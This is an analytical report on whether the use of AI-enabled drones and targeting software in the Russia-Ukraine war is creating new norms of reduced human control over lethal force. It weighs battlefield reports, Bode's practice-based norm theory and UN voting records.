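# The Ukraine War as a "Living Laboratory" for Norms on Military AI

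## Where the phrase comes from, and how use in war can create norms

Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eight years after it annexed Crimea. Both armies have since fought with drones, targeting software and other systems that contain some artificial intelligence (AI), on a noticeably different scale from earlier wars. Analysts, journalists and officials have come to call the war a "living laboratory" for military AI, meaning a place where engineers and soldiers try such systems in real combat and improve them. They also call it a "living lab", "war lab" or "testing ground".

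Taken literally, calling Ukraine a "living laboratory" is a technical claim that people develop and test weapons there and the weapons get better as a result. Many readers also take the phrase as a claim about norms, that what soldiers do in Ukraine will come to count as acceptable elsewhere. The two claims need different evidence. Records of software updates and hit rates could settle the technical claim. The claim about norms needs evidence of what governments and armed forces regard as proper conduct, since weapons can improve without changing those views.

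### Basic terms

A norm is a group's shared understanding of what conduct is appropriate, whether or not outsiders agree. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics at the University of Southern Denmark, has done much of the research behind the claim that use in war can create norms. She pointed out in an interview with Ruigrok (2026), in *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, that slavery was once a norm in this sense. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, distinguishes legal norms, which states write into treaties or non-binding texts such as political declarations, from social norms, which often stay unwritten and which officials rarely discuss in public. A practice is a repeated pattern in how militaries design, test and use a system.

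An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that waits over an area, finds a target and explodes on it. It may or may not be autonomous. Many drones have a more limited function called terminal guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone through the last stretch of flight, usually to a target a person has picked. This helps against jamming, the radio interference that cuts the link between a drone and its pilot or blocks satellite navigation. Decision support systems are software that gathers and analyses data to help people make decisions, and may suggest targets or actions. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, funds, tests and promotes new systems of all these kinds.

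Human control, often called "meaningful human control" by diplomats, is people's ability to understand, decide on and stop a use of force. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Neither arrangement alone guarantees much control. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze and Bode, 2025) sets a more demanding test, which it calls human agency. A person must be able to understand the system and reasonably foresee its effects in the situation at hand, deliberate and decide in time, and affect how the system is used. An operator who approves every attack can still fail that test for lack of time or information, or through automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than one's own judgement warrants.

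### The history of the phrase

Commentators called Ukraine a test site before they called it a "living lab". In November 2022 the New York Times ran the headline "For Western Weapons, the Ukraine War Is a Beta Test". The phrase "living lab" was being applied to AI by March 2023 at the latest, when National Defense magazine published the commentary *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare* (Fontes and Kamminga, 2023). Robin Fontes, a retired US Army major general who had helped to run Army Cyber Command, and Jorrit Kamminga asked whether the war showed that AI had changed the character of warfare. They answered "Not yet" and cautioned that a drone war is not immediately an AI war.

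Fontes and Kamminga themselves described Ukraine as a laboratory for the next form of warfare. They argued that AI-enabled systems differ from conventional weapons because the longer forces deploy them, the more data engineers collect and use directly to improve them. They gave the example of the US company Primer, which kept retraining its tools for analysing unencrypted Russian radio traffic so that they could cope with soldiers' slang for weapons. They found that AI was most widely used to analyse satellite images and other location data. They also noted that the laboratory was limited because countries were reluctant to give Ukraine their most advanced systems, partly for fear that these would fall into the wrong hands.

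The next landmark was a February 2024 report from Kyiv in TIME magazine, *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024). Companies were now at the centre of the story. The article opened with Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analytics company Palantir, crossing the Polish border on foot in June 2022 to meet Ukraine's leaders. The standfirst of the print version, *The War Lab*, credited tech companies and President Zelensky's government jointly with turning the country's battlefields into a testing ground. By the end of the same month, GZERO Media's *Ukraine's AI battlefield* was using the phrase without attribution, telling readers that Ukraine "has been described as" a living lab.

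Academic researchers handled the phrase more carefully. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) wrote that "some experts" describe the invasion as a testing ground or living lab for AI warfare, citing the TIME article and the commentary by Fontes and Kamminga. They agreed that the scale of AI use was new, but added that the armies did not use AI all the time or for every task. They had little public information on either side's decision support software, and could not establish whether some Ukrainian artillery programs contained AI or only older automation. They warned that it is hard to identify a system's role in any particular attack without privileged access, and offered their findings as signs of trends, not as a definitive description.

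The scholars whose theory supports the claim about norms attributed the laboratory phrase to other people. Some writers have since made similar claims in their own voice. After more than four years of war, Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, stated as fact that Ukraine was a proving ground for the future of warfare.

### How a norm can grow out of practice

Scholars of international relations have mostly looked for new norms in public forums, where campaigners and diplomats argue and states negotiate texts. For autonomous weapons, the main forum has been Geneva, where states have debated them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, and since 2017 in a Group of Governmental Experts. The group works by consensus and has moved slowly. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international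 relations*, objected early on that this focus on deliberation left out what militaries do.

*Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (Bode 2023, *European Journal of International Relations*) developed the objection into a theory that norms can emerge both from public deliberation and from designing weapons, training people to use them and operating them. This second process happens mostly out of public view and often before diplomats take an interest.

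Target profiles show how this can happen during design. The designers of a sensor-guided weapon have to specify which pattern of heat, sound, radar reflection or image will count as a target. A broad profile misses fewer real targets but also matches more things that nobody meant to hit, so someone has to decide how much error is tolerable. Bode and Huelss (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* that this decision is a value judgement, and that it enters the weapon as a technical setting without public debate.

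When crews work with a machine in the same way for years, that way of working becomes ordinary and may come to seem acceptable or even desirable. Bode and Huelss distinguish normality, meaning what is usual, from normativity, meaning what people hold to be right, though they say the two are rarely separable in real cases. The theory depends heavily on the shift from usual to right, which Bode and Huelss concede still needs detailed study.

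Public debate may catch up later, and they describe four possible outcomes. Governments may draw attention to a practice's harms and try to change it. They may endorse the practice, which encourages militaries to continue. They may write a new rule that only some states join, as with the 2021 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which exists alongside the older non-proliferation treaty. Or they may never raise the matter. Bode found that states in Geneva ignored existing weapons with autonomous functions, argued that these were irrelevant to the debate, or approved of them, rather than scrutinizing them.

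A norm on military AI could spread from Ukraine without any change to treaties or other law. In customary international law, what states do helps to create a binding rule only if they also believe that the law requires it. Bode's *Contesting Use of Force Norms Through Technological Practices* distinguishes this legal notion of "state practice" from the many practices that shape a wider sense of what is appropriate.

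### Evidence from three kinds of weapon and software

Most of the evidence comes from AutoNorms, a project that Bode has led since August 2020 with money from the European Research Council. The project follows China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, according to *Transforming Norms Research through Practices* in the European Commission's research database. Ukraine is not on the list, and the project's summary mentions the war as a present-day example of loitering munitions in use. The theory therefore rests mainly on other cases, and it is not yet clear how well it fits Ukraine.

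Air defence systems have the longest record of using autonomous functions. Engineers began adding these functions in the 1960s because navies feared that human crews would react too slowly to low-flying anti-ship missiles. Ship-mounted guns such as the American Phalanx, in service since the late 1970s, can track and engage targets fully automatically. On the French Crotale, the operator has a short time to override the software's choice of sensor. By one estimate, 89 states now operate some type of air defence system.

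Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied how this had changed the operator's job. They compiled a catalogue of 28 systems from open sources and, as Bode explained when the study came out, combined it with an analysis of well-known failures: the shooting-down of three airliners (Iran Air 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines MH17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines PS752 in 2020) and two friendly-fire incidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They found that operators had turned from active controllers into supervisors, who had little to do for long stretches and then had to act at once on the output of a machine they could not fully understand. Operators often had a couple of seconds to approve or refuse an attack; in her interview with Ruigrok, Bode spoke of "as little as ten seconds".

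One practical reason to study disasters is that accidents force militaries to explain themselves. Bode told Ruigrok that more people spoke up and more reports appeared after such crises. But five failures cannot show how good crews' judgment is on an ordinary day, and a catalogue built from brochures and press releases is better evidence of what a system can do than of how soldiers use it.

Loitering munitions date from the 1980s, and at least 15 militaries have them. Most manufacturers say that a person stays in or on the loop, but many of them also hint that their products could attack without one. Bode concludes that many of these weapons have a latent capacity to do so, and she expects that a force with this capacity may eventually use it under the pressure of war. Her fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction, and part of the evidence for the capacity is sales material from firms with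 an interest in making their products sound advanced.

Time and distance weaken control even when the operator makes the final decision to strike. The anti-personnel models that Bode and Watts examined can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have a range of 5 to 50 km. A munition that can fly 50 km in any direction could in principle strike anywhere in an area of nearly 8,000 square kilometres. The person who launches it may not know what it will hit, and the situation on the ground can change before the operator has to decide.

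An attack looks much the same to someone on the ground whether or not an operator approved it, so it is hard to establish what happened. The Kargu-2, a loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM, is an example. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it without direct human control a year earlier, against retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Many news outlets called this the first use of an autonomous weapon in battle. STM's chief executive replied that the drone cannot select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button", but before the UN report STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, judged the claim of autonomous use difficult to verify.

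With decision support systems, a human still makes the decision, but it is unclear how much judgment that involves. Bode and her colleagues looked at three cases: software used in the Russia-Ukraine war, software used in the Israel-Hamas war, and Project Maven, a US programme that uses AI to find possible targets in drone video, satellite images and other data. An official of US Central Command said that Maven had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and that people had double-checked its recommendations. By this account a human was in the loop, but it is unclear how long the checks took or what other information the checkers had. Bode thinks people in this position could trust the system too readily (automation bias), prefer acting to waiting, or move too fast to think. These tendencies are well documented in general, but their effect on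 particular strikes is much harder to trace. She treats the three cases as representative, which is hard to confirm because they are also the ones journalists have covered most.

Bode concludes that there is already a norm of accepting a reduced form of human control as appropriate. States created it unintentionally over decades, through one design decision after another, and she wants policymakers to make an explicit choice instead.

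Bode's studies concentrate on the moment of attack, but Nathan Wood of Hamburg University of Technology argues that limits set in advance, on where a weapon may operate and what it may strike, can preserve control and responsibility even when nobody approves the individual attack. Someone who agrees with him can accept everything Bode reports about operators who have only seconds to decide and still deny that control has shrunk. Bode also wants people to exercise control throughout a system's life, starting with its design, but she doubts that existing systems were built with that in mind. Advance limits also do little for an operator who has to recognise an airliner on a radar screen.

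### Four steps that evidence can support or undermine

Four things have to happen for a practice among soldiers in Ukraine to become accepted worldwide. The breakdown into four steps is this report's own, not Bode and her colleagues', and is meant to let each step be checked separately.

1. **Repetition.** Armed forces use a system in the same way again and again.
2. **Acceptance.** They, and others who know about it, treat that use as proper.
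3. **Copying.** Other armed forces take it up because of what they have seen.
4. **Effect on rules.** The pattern shapes what governments write into doctrine, policy or international texts.

Repetition, which ought to be the easiest to document, is hard to trace because much of the relevant activity is secret. The AutoNorms researchers could not watch military exercises in Russia or China, so they relied on company literature, comparisons with similar civilian technology, and conversations with diplomats and experts. These sources can establish that the same design keeps recurring, but it is harder to know whether crews keep using it in the same way.

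The method is weakest at showing acceptance, because people can follow a practice without believing it is right. A navy may give its operators only five seconds because an incoming missile allows no more, and regret it. A unit under fire may do something its own officers think is wrong. Silence from other governments is just as ambiguous, since they may approve, be unaware, or have other priorities. Public justifications, training manuals, or the treatment of officers who break with the routine would be better evidence. AutoNorms has some evidence of this kind, because some states in Geneva presented existing systems with human operators as "best practices".

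A practice can spread among states without any of them copying another. Eighty-nine states have air defence systems, but many of them faced the same fast missiles and could buy from the same few manufacturers, so they might have adopted similar arrangements independently. To show copying, one would need to find a force that changed its conduct and cited another force's experience as the reason.

Widespread use of a weapon does not always lead to rules that permit it, as the history of landmines shows. Armies laid anti-personnel mines on a wide scale from the Second World War onwards. Public discussion of them began only in the 1970s, and in 1997 the Ottawa Treaty banned them. Bode and Huelss cite the case to show how far debate lags behind deployment, but it also shows that decades of routine use can end in a prohibition. Their theory is compatible with either acceptance or prohibition, so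 repeated use alone does not predict which will follow. Nadibaidze and Bode found that, as of July 2025, no binding international rules dealt specifically with military AI, although the general law of armed conflict applied to its use.

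## What reports from the battlefield show about human control

A practice can become a norm only if soldiers repeat it, so it matters how much decision-making soldiers in Ukraine have handed over to software. Most of the evidence comes from Ukrainian soldiers and officials, and from companies that sell to them. They are close to the fighting, but many of them benefit if Ukraine's technology looks impressive or Russia's weapons look frightening.

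### Software for finding and choosing targets

Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield that commanders and many ordinary soldiers use on a phone or tablet to see enemy positions and plan operations. Its data come from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, scouts, allied governments, and informants in occupied territory who report through chatbots. A volunteer group, Aerorozvidka, started Delta in 2016 and transferred it to the Ministry of Defence in 2023. The volunteers built it without machine learning, and engineers added AI later. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, traced Delta's history in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

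Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published by CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews and covers the war up to about the end of 2024. It describes algorithms that ranked live drone videos by how much was happening in them, so that analysts saw fighting and troop movements before empty fields. People still did most of the classifying and logged most of the results on the map. After a flight, the team ran automatic detection only on the hardest footage, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video. This saved computing power, but it meant that the software was used most on the footage people were least able to check by eye. By August 2026, The Insider's *General AI* (2026) was describing Delta as a whole battlefield management ecosystem. It is hard to tell from outside how much of the analysts' work software has since taken over.

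Some of the tools that feed Delta influence what people look at. Zvook, a network of microphones, picks out the sound of drones and cruise missiles and usually puts a detection on the map within 12 seconds. Many radar crews keep their sets off to avoid attracting Russian fire and switch them on mainly when Zvook raises an alert. Bondar reports a false-positive rate of 1.6 per cent but doesn't say how many missiles the microphones miss, which would matter more to these crews.

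Griselda does similar work with words. It transcribes intercepted Russian conversations, sifts soldiers' group chats, some of which receive thousands of messages a day, and picks out names, places and equipment. The results go to Delta, and drone operators can then send a drone to the spot to look, which is a real human check. The company's founder, Oleksiy Teplukhin, estimated that the software cuts human labour by 99 per cent. CSIS repeats the figure among its key findings, but it is the seller's own estimate. If it is right, very few people are listening to the original recordings, and a transcription mistake would be hard to notice.

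Kropyva and GIS Arta may not involve AI. A Ukrainian gunner enters the enemy's coordinates in Kropyva on a tablet, and the program sends them to the nearest available battery with the aiming already calculated. The volunteer organisation Army SOS developed it in 2014. According to CSIS, 90 to 95 per cent of artillery units have adopted it, and it routinely cuts the time between order and strike by up to a factor of ten. That leaves less time to reconsider a strike, whether or not the program uses AI. GIS Arta, which also helps to coordinate artillery strikes, became famous in Western newspapers as "Uber for artillery", but Ukrainian officials told Bondar that Kropyva was more widely used and more important. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish rule-based programs, which always give the same output for the same input, from systems that learn from data. Fixed formulas are enough to aim a gun,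 so these two programs may be ordinary automation even when they appear on a list of Ukrainian "AI systems".

Alex Karp of Palantir told TIME for its 2024 report from Kyiv that his company's software was behind "most of the targeting" in Ukraine. One Palantir product, MetaConstellation, combines satellite images and other data so that analysts can look for targets. Officers then decide what to strike. But "targeting" can mean spotting a vehicle, choosing it as a target, calculating the shot or approving it. If nine in ten artillery units aim with Kropyva, Palantir's software can hardly be doing most of the aiming, and Karp may have meant the earlier work of finding targets. Outsiders would need to know how many strikes there were, and how often officers rejected what the software offered, to test even this narrower claim.

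Karp met Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, in May 2026 to discuss letting partners train AI models on data from the war. The Insider reports that Palantir keeps a small team in Kyiv to adapt its software to the needs of the front, and that Gotham, its platform for armies and intelligence agencies, is described as an "AI-powered kill chain". That slogan seems to conflict with the assurance that the software only supports decisions, but it is weak evidence of how command posts use the software.

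### Why jamming moves decisions on board

The most common Ukrainian-built drones are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers by live video over a radio link. Russian units protect valuable equipment with jammers that block signals within roughly 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses the link just as the drone comes in to strike. Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes block Ukraine's own drones. Operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions typically succeeded only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that even very skilled pilots managed only 30 to 50 per cent.

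A drone that can finish the flight by itself does not need the link at the worst moment. VGI-9, which manufacturers described to Bondar as one of the most widely used targeting systems, shows how terminal guidance does this:

1. The pilot enters a PIN code before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function.
2. The pilot flies to the area by video, with an enlarged picture in one corner of the screen and a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the signal.
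3. If jamming breaks the connection on the way, a cruise control holds height, speed and direction until the drone comes out on the other side.
4. The pilot finds a target and locks on to it.
5. The software steers the final descent. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank.

A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100, and the pilot hands over control by flipping a single switch. Bondar's interviewees said that guidance of this kind raised the success rate from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Several agreed on these figures, but the figures are recollections rather than results from a controlled trial. They also measure only whether a drone reached the target its pilot picked, not whether the pilot picked the right one.

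Other modules go further and find possible targets for the pilot. ZIR, also Ukrainian, detects and locks on to targets from a kilometre away. Its developers trained the software on open-source data to identify tanks, artillery and infantry, as well as civilian cars and minivans. A category can be used to exclude things or to attack them, so we cannot know from the list alone what happens to a minivan. Someone has to decide, and that is a value judgement of the kind Bode and Huelss describe.

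### Drones that reportedly chose their own targets

Journalists have described at least two cases as the first autonomous attack in history, the disputed one in Libya and a later one involving the Saker Scout. The Scout is a Ukrainian drone that carries about 3 kg over roughly 12 km and has software to recognise military vehicles. Press reports in 2023 said it had attacked vehicles without an operator's approval, on a small scale. The reports relied on the manufacturer's word and did not identify a particular strike that others could examine.

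New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) gave a more detailed account on 10 June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from about mid-2024. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, switched to what he called "Terminator mode", and searched an area for anything to attack. Nobody could watch or stop them. "There is no connection to the drone at all", he said, as relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

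Kokhanovskyy's firm makes such drones, and he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, which would be hard to reconcile with its official ban on AI in the final stage of an attack. The drones sent back no video, so the only physical evidence is the bodies and wrecked truck that later flights found. These could have had another cause, since this was one of the most heavily contested parts of the front. It is also not known what the rest of the ten drones hit, if anything. A Ukrainian commander quoted in InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) said that his pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions. Both men may be telling the truth, since Kokhanovskyy presented the test as a one-off. But one test is not yet a practice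 in the sense that Bode's theory requires.

The evidence about Russian drones is better. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone of the Molniya type came down near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published the findings of Ukrainian investigators on 24 August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives a full account. The drone was one of about six flying together, and none of them was transmitting. The investigators examined the wreckage of the drone that crashed and of other Molniyas, and found cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. They also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell them in Russia, but buyers can get them through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*).

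The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering, but they do not prove that software chose the target, because a drone can also fly to a preprogrammed point. The claim that software chose it depends on evidence from the minicomputer in the drone that killed the three people. Its Russian operators had not encrypted it, so Ukrainian experts could read its code and the terrain images it used to navigate. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack. The investigators believe that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that the software then searched there for a target, such as a propane tank.

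On this account, a person made the decision that put civilians in danger by sending an explosive to a petrol station in a city, although headlines called the drone fully autonomous. The software apparently made a narrower choice and then failed to carry it out. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), the drone hit a wall and the debris killed the three people. A human pilot might also have crashed, but one with a working link could have seen people nearby and turned away.

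Ukraine is a party to the war, and its own officials and experts are the source for what the code contained. New York Times reporters saw two other wrecked drones and photographed the Nvidia module inside each, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Other reports suggest that the attack was not isolated. Ukraine says that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May and that investigators had found similar wreckage before 6 July. According to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Zelensky, said that Russian troops also used an AI-driven model, the V2U, against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. This would fit the Russian method that Bondar described in an April 2026 study. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign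 Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) summarises the method: Russia tries available AI tools in combat and then scales up what works.

Ukraine is running similar trials. Fedorov, by then out of office, said that the country's armed forces were testing AI systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. There are no reports of deaths from these systems. His statement is stronger evidence than Kokhanovskyy's because he had been the minister responsible and was describing current work by his own side.

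Investigators could reconstruct the Zaporizhzhia attack largely because the Russians left the software readable and some of the drones failed to explode. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, which would also hinder anyone investigating a Ukrainian strike. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, making violations harder to verify and easier to deny. Where video exists, it can show where a strike happened, but usually not whether a pilot or a program chose the target. For a report on the partly AI-operated Hornet, France 24 journalists studied 13 videos of Ukrainian drone strikes and placed nine of the strikes more than 80 km behind the front (republished in Modern Ghana as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian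 convoys*).

### What people still decide

In most attacks for which there is evidence, a person still chooses the target. Bondar concluded that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, and that AI performed separate functions such as navigation or recognition while people decided whether to attack. In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones the country made that year. In December 2024 they attacked near the village of Lyptsi with ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. The Lyutyi, a long-range drone that has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies part of its route autonomously. Its operator works from a plan of 15 to 20 pages and mostly steers the final approach by hand.

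Her account is now about two years old. If the 2024 test happened, it fell within the period she covered, and her interviewees either did not know of it or did not think a single trial counted as fielding a weapon. Her main finding has held up reasonably well. Meduza's account from August 2026 still describes only one use of machine vision at scale in attacks, which is locking on to a target after a human chooses it. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that Zelensky has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027.

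Why people remain involved matters a good deal for the claim about norms. Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that recognition software had once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody was killed, but those who saw the mistake concluded that they could not delegate such decisions to a machine. She said every branch of the military she had spoken to distrusted the technology and kept a human in the loop more for safety than for ethical reasons.

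According to Bondar, many Ukrainian forces keep humans in control because they judge that current systems make too many errors, and they could reverse that judgement when the software improves. An observer who saw only the routine could mistake it for acceptance of a norm of human control. The Fourth Law is already working towards drones whose pilots would only launch them and mark a point on a map. Bondar's explanation comes from conversations and may understate the scruples of individual soldiers, such as the commander who stressed his care to avoid civilian casualties.

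### From the last human decision to the impact

With terminal guidance, unlike in a search without a pilot, a pilot chooses the target but may be unable to make corrections before the drone arrives. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second and its pilot locks on to a truck 500 metres away. The drone arrives about 33 seconds later. If a jammer covers the last 300 metres, the pilot can make corrections for the first 13 seconds but not for the last 20. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about 45 metres in 33 seconds, enough to come out of a house and reach the truck.

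Better software can lengthen this gap. According to CSIS, developers have extended the range of target recognition from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in good conditions. At 2 km, the flight after lock-on takes more than two minutes. The pilot has still seen a particular truck and judged it to be a target, so the main danger is that something changes during the flight.

Now suppose that the crew sends the same drone 4 km to search an area on its own. It flies for about four and a half minutes before the search begins, and nobody can know how long the search will take. During the flight, a person could walk almost 400 metres into the area, and a car could drive several kilometres. More importantly, the crew has never seen the target. They have chosen a place, a time and a set of things to look for, and have left the software to determine whether a particular object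 is one of them.

Limits set in advance, which Nathan Wood defends, could still give the crew some control, but only as far as the crew knows who is inside the area. A stretch of front line with no civilians may still hold medics, wounded men, the crew's own troops or soldiers trying to surrender. A pilot watching by video who sees a man raise his hands can steer away while the link lasts, but nobody would see the man in the mode that Kokhanovskyy described.

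## Whether other governments and written rules have followed

If officials come to accept letting software choose whom to attack, this should eventually show in what they write, sign and vote for. Ukraine is the obvious place to look first because its government has the most direct experience of these weapons and the strongest reasons to want more of them.

### Ukraine's own rules

In June 2026 company representatives said that Ukraine bans AI from making the final decision to attack, and that talks on relaxing the ban were under way. Ukrainian units openly use terminal guidance, so the ban can hardly cover everything that software does in the last seconds of a flight. More plausibly, it means that a person has to pick the target, after which the software may steer. On that reading, a pilot who locks on to a truck with VGI-9 would be obeying the rule. But a pilot who has one second to accept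 a target that the software proposes might also be obeying it, and this is the kind of minimal human control that worries Bode.

The defence ministry describes its policy in similar terms. Danylo Tsvok heads an AI centre that the ministry founded in March 2026. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reports that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop for combat decisions as a matter of principle, but that Tsvok thinks AI systems could eventually outpace humans. Tsvok wants a single operating system to recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Human commanders would still decide, but the system is meant to save time, and a commander who stops to question a recommendation loses some of that time.

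Other statements from Kyiv favour fewer limits. Officials have named full autonomy as their aim, and they have a practical reason to want it. The army is short of front-line troops and already uses ground robots to make up for the shortage. According to Bondar, the digital ministry's white paper on AI is not meant to limit military uses. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because governments often regulate civilian and military technology separately. The European Union's AI Act also excludes systems that are exclusively for military use, and nobody takes this as a European endorsement of autonomous weapons.

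Officials can ban autonomous attacks and still aim for full autonomy if they see the ban as temporary. This would fit the distrust of current software that Bondar found among Ukrainian units, the talks on relaxing the ban, and the tests of target-selecting systems in Crimea that Fedorov described. Such tests are hard to reconcile with a strict ban unless officials exempt trials or had already changed the rule. Still, the ban is evidence, which front-line practice cannot provide, that someone in government thought autonomous attacks needed a rule. Companies apparently think the rule has enough force to be worth renegotiating.

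### What foreign companies and armies take from Ukraine

Since July 2025, Brave1 has run a scheme called Test in Ukraine, in which foreign firms send products to Ukrainian units for testing and receive reports on how the products performed. "This is the place where you can understand whether your system works," Tsvok told Hunder. Brave1 also has a Dataroom, where allied countries can train their software on battlefield data. The American firm Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage.

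The most detailed arrangement is with Britain. On 25 September 2026 the British Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training drone software. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that the platform holds more than 5 million labelled battlefield frames, most of them from Delta, along with sensor data on millions of detected objects. The ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset, and Ukraine removes identifying details and delays the release to avoid endangering its troops. Ukraine had already shared training data with allies, but officials in London said no outside government had been given this kind of access before.

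This is good evidence that equipment and data are reaching other countries, but much weaker evidence that other governments now accept less human control. A labelled picture of a tank doesn't show who approved the strike or how long that person thought about it. A British company could use the picture to train an autonomous weapon or a warning system that only alerts a soldier. Britain voted for the UN's 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, so its government evidently sees no contradiction between taking an interest in the technology and supporting talks on how to limit it.

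When one army shares a dataset with another, it could still pass on the value judgements that Bode and Huelss describe, without any official discussing them. The Avengers dataset, for example, has an infantry category, and somebody in Ukraine had to decide which figures in the pictures belong to it. How the annotators labelled a wounded soldier, or one with his hands up, may affect how a British drone later classifies such a person.

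Under its scheme, the British ministry especially wants drones that keep their full functions when communications are poor or satellite navigation is unavailable, which is when an operator is least able to intervene. It could allow a drone in those conditions to continue only towards a target that a person has already chosen, or it could let the drone look for a new one. We cannot tell from an invitation to companies which it will choose, but if it chose the second option and cited Ukrainian experience, that would be evidence of a norm spreading.

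### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 and has returned to the subject every year since. In the first resolution, states expressed concern and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. None of the resolutions bans a weapon or opens treaty negotiations.

| Date of vote | For / against / abstaining | Ukraine | Russia | United States | China |
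|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 / 4 / 11 | For or not voting | Against | For or not voting | Abstained |
| 2 December 2024 | 166 / 3 / 15 | Abstained | Against | For | Abstained |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 / 6 / 7 | For or not voting | Against | Against | Abstained |

The 2023 positions come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), and the 2025 positions come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Both list only the states that opposed or abstained, so a country missing from them either voted yes or did not vote. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) provides a full roll call for 2024. Support seems to have held up since then, as Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour of what appears to be the 2026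 text.

Ukraine's abstention in 2024 is the closest these votes come to showing an effect of the war. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, which also have reason to fear Russia, abstained too. None of the six had opposed the 2023 resolution or abstained on it. The war may have made them want fewer limits on autonomous weapons.

The next vote makes that explanation harder to believe. By December 2025 the war had lasted another year and drones had become more important, yet only Poland was still abstaining. A difference between the two texts may explain more. The 2024 resolution set up a new round of talks in New York, outside the Geneva process. The 2025 resolution encouraged states to hold further exchanges but did not require more such talks, which Stop Killer Robots criticized in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Governments that disliked a second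 forum would have had less to object to. This is an inference from the timing, and the governments may have had other reasons.

The evidence is clearer for landmines, where governments moved to leave a specific treaty for a reason connected with the war. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawing from the Ottawa Treaty, citing the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus. But they were reacting to that threat, and did not say that seeing soldiers lay mines in Ukraine had convinced them the practice was proper, as the theory that norms emerge from practice would require.

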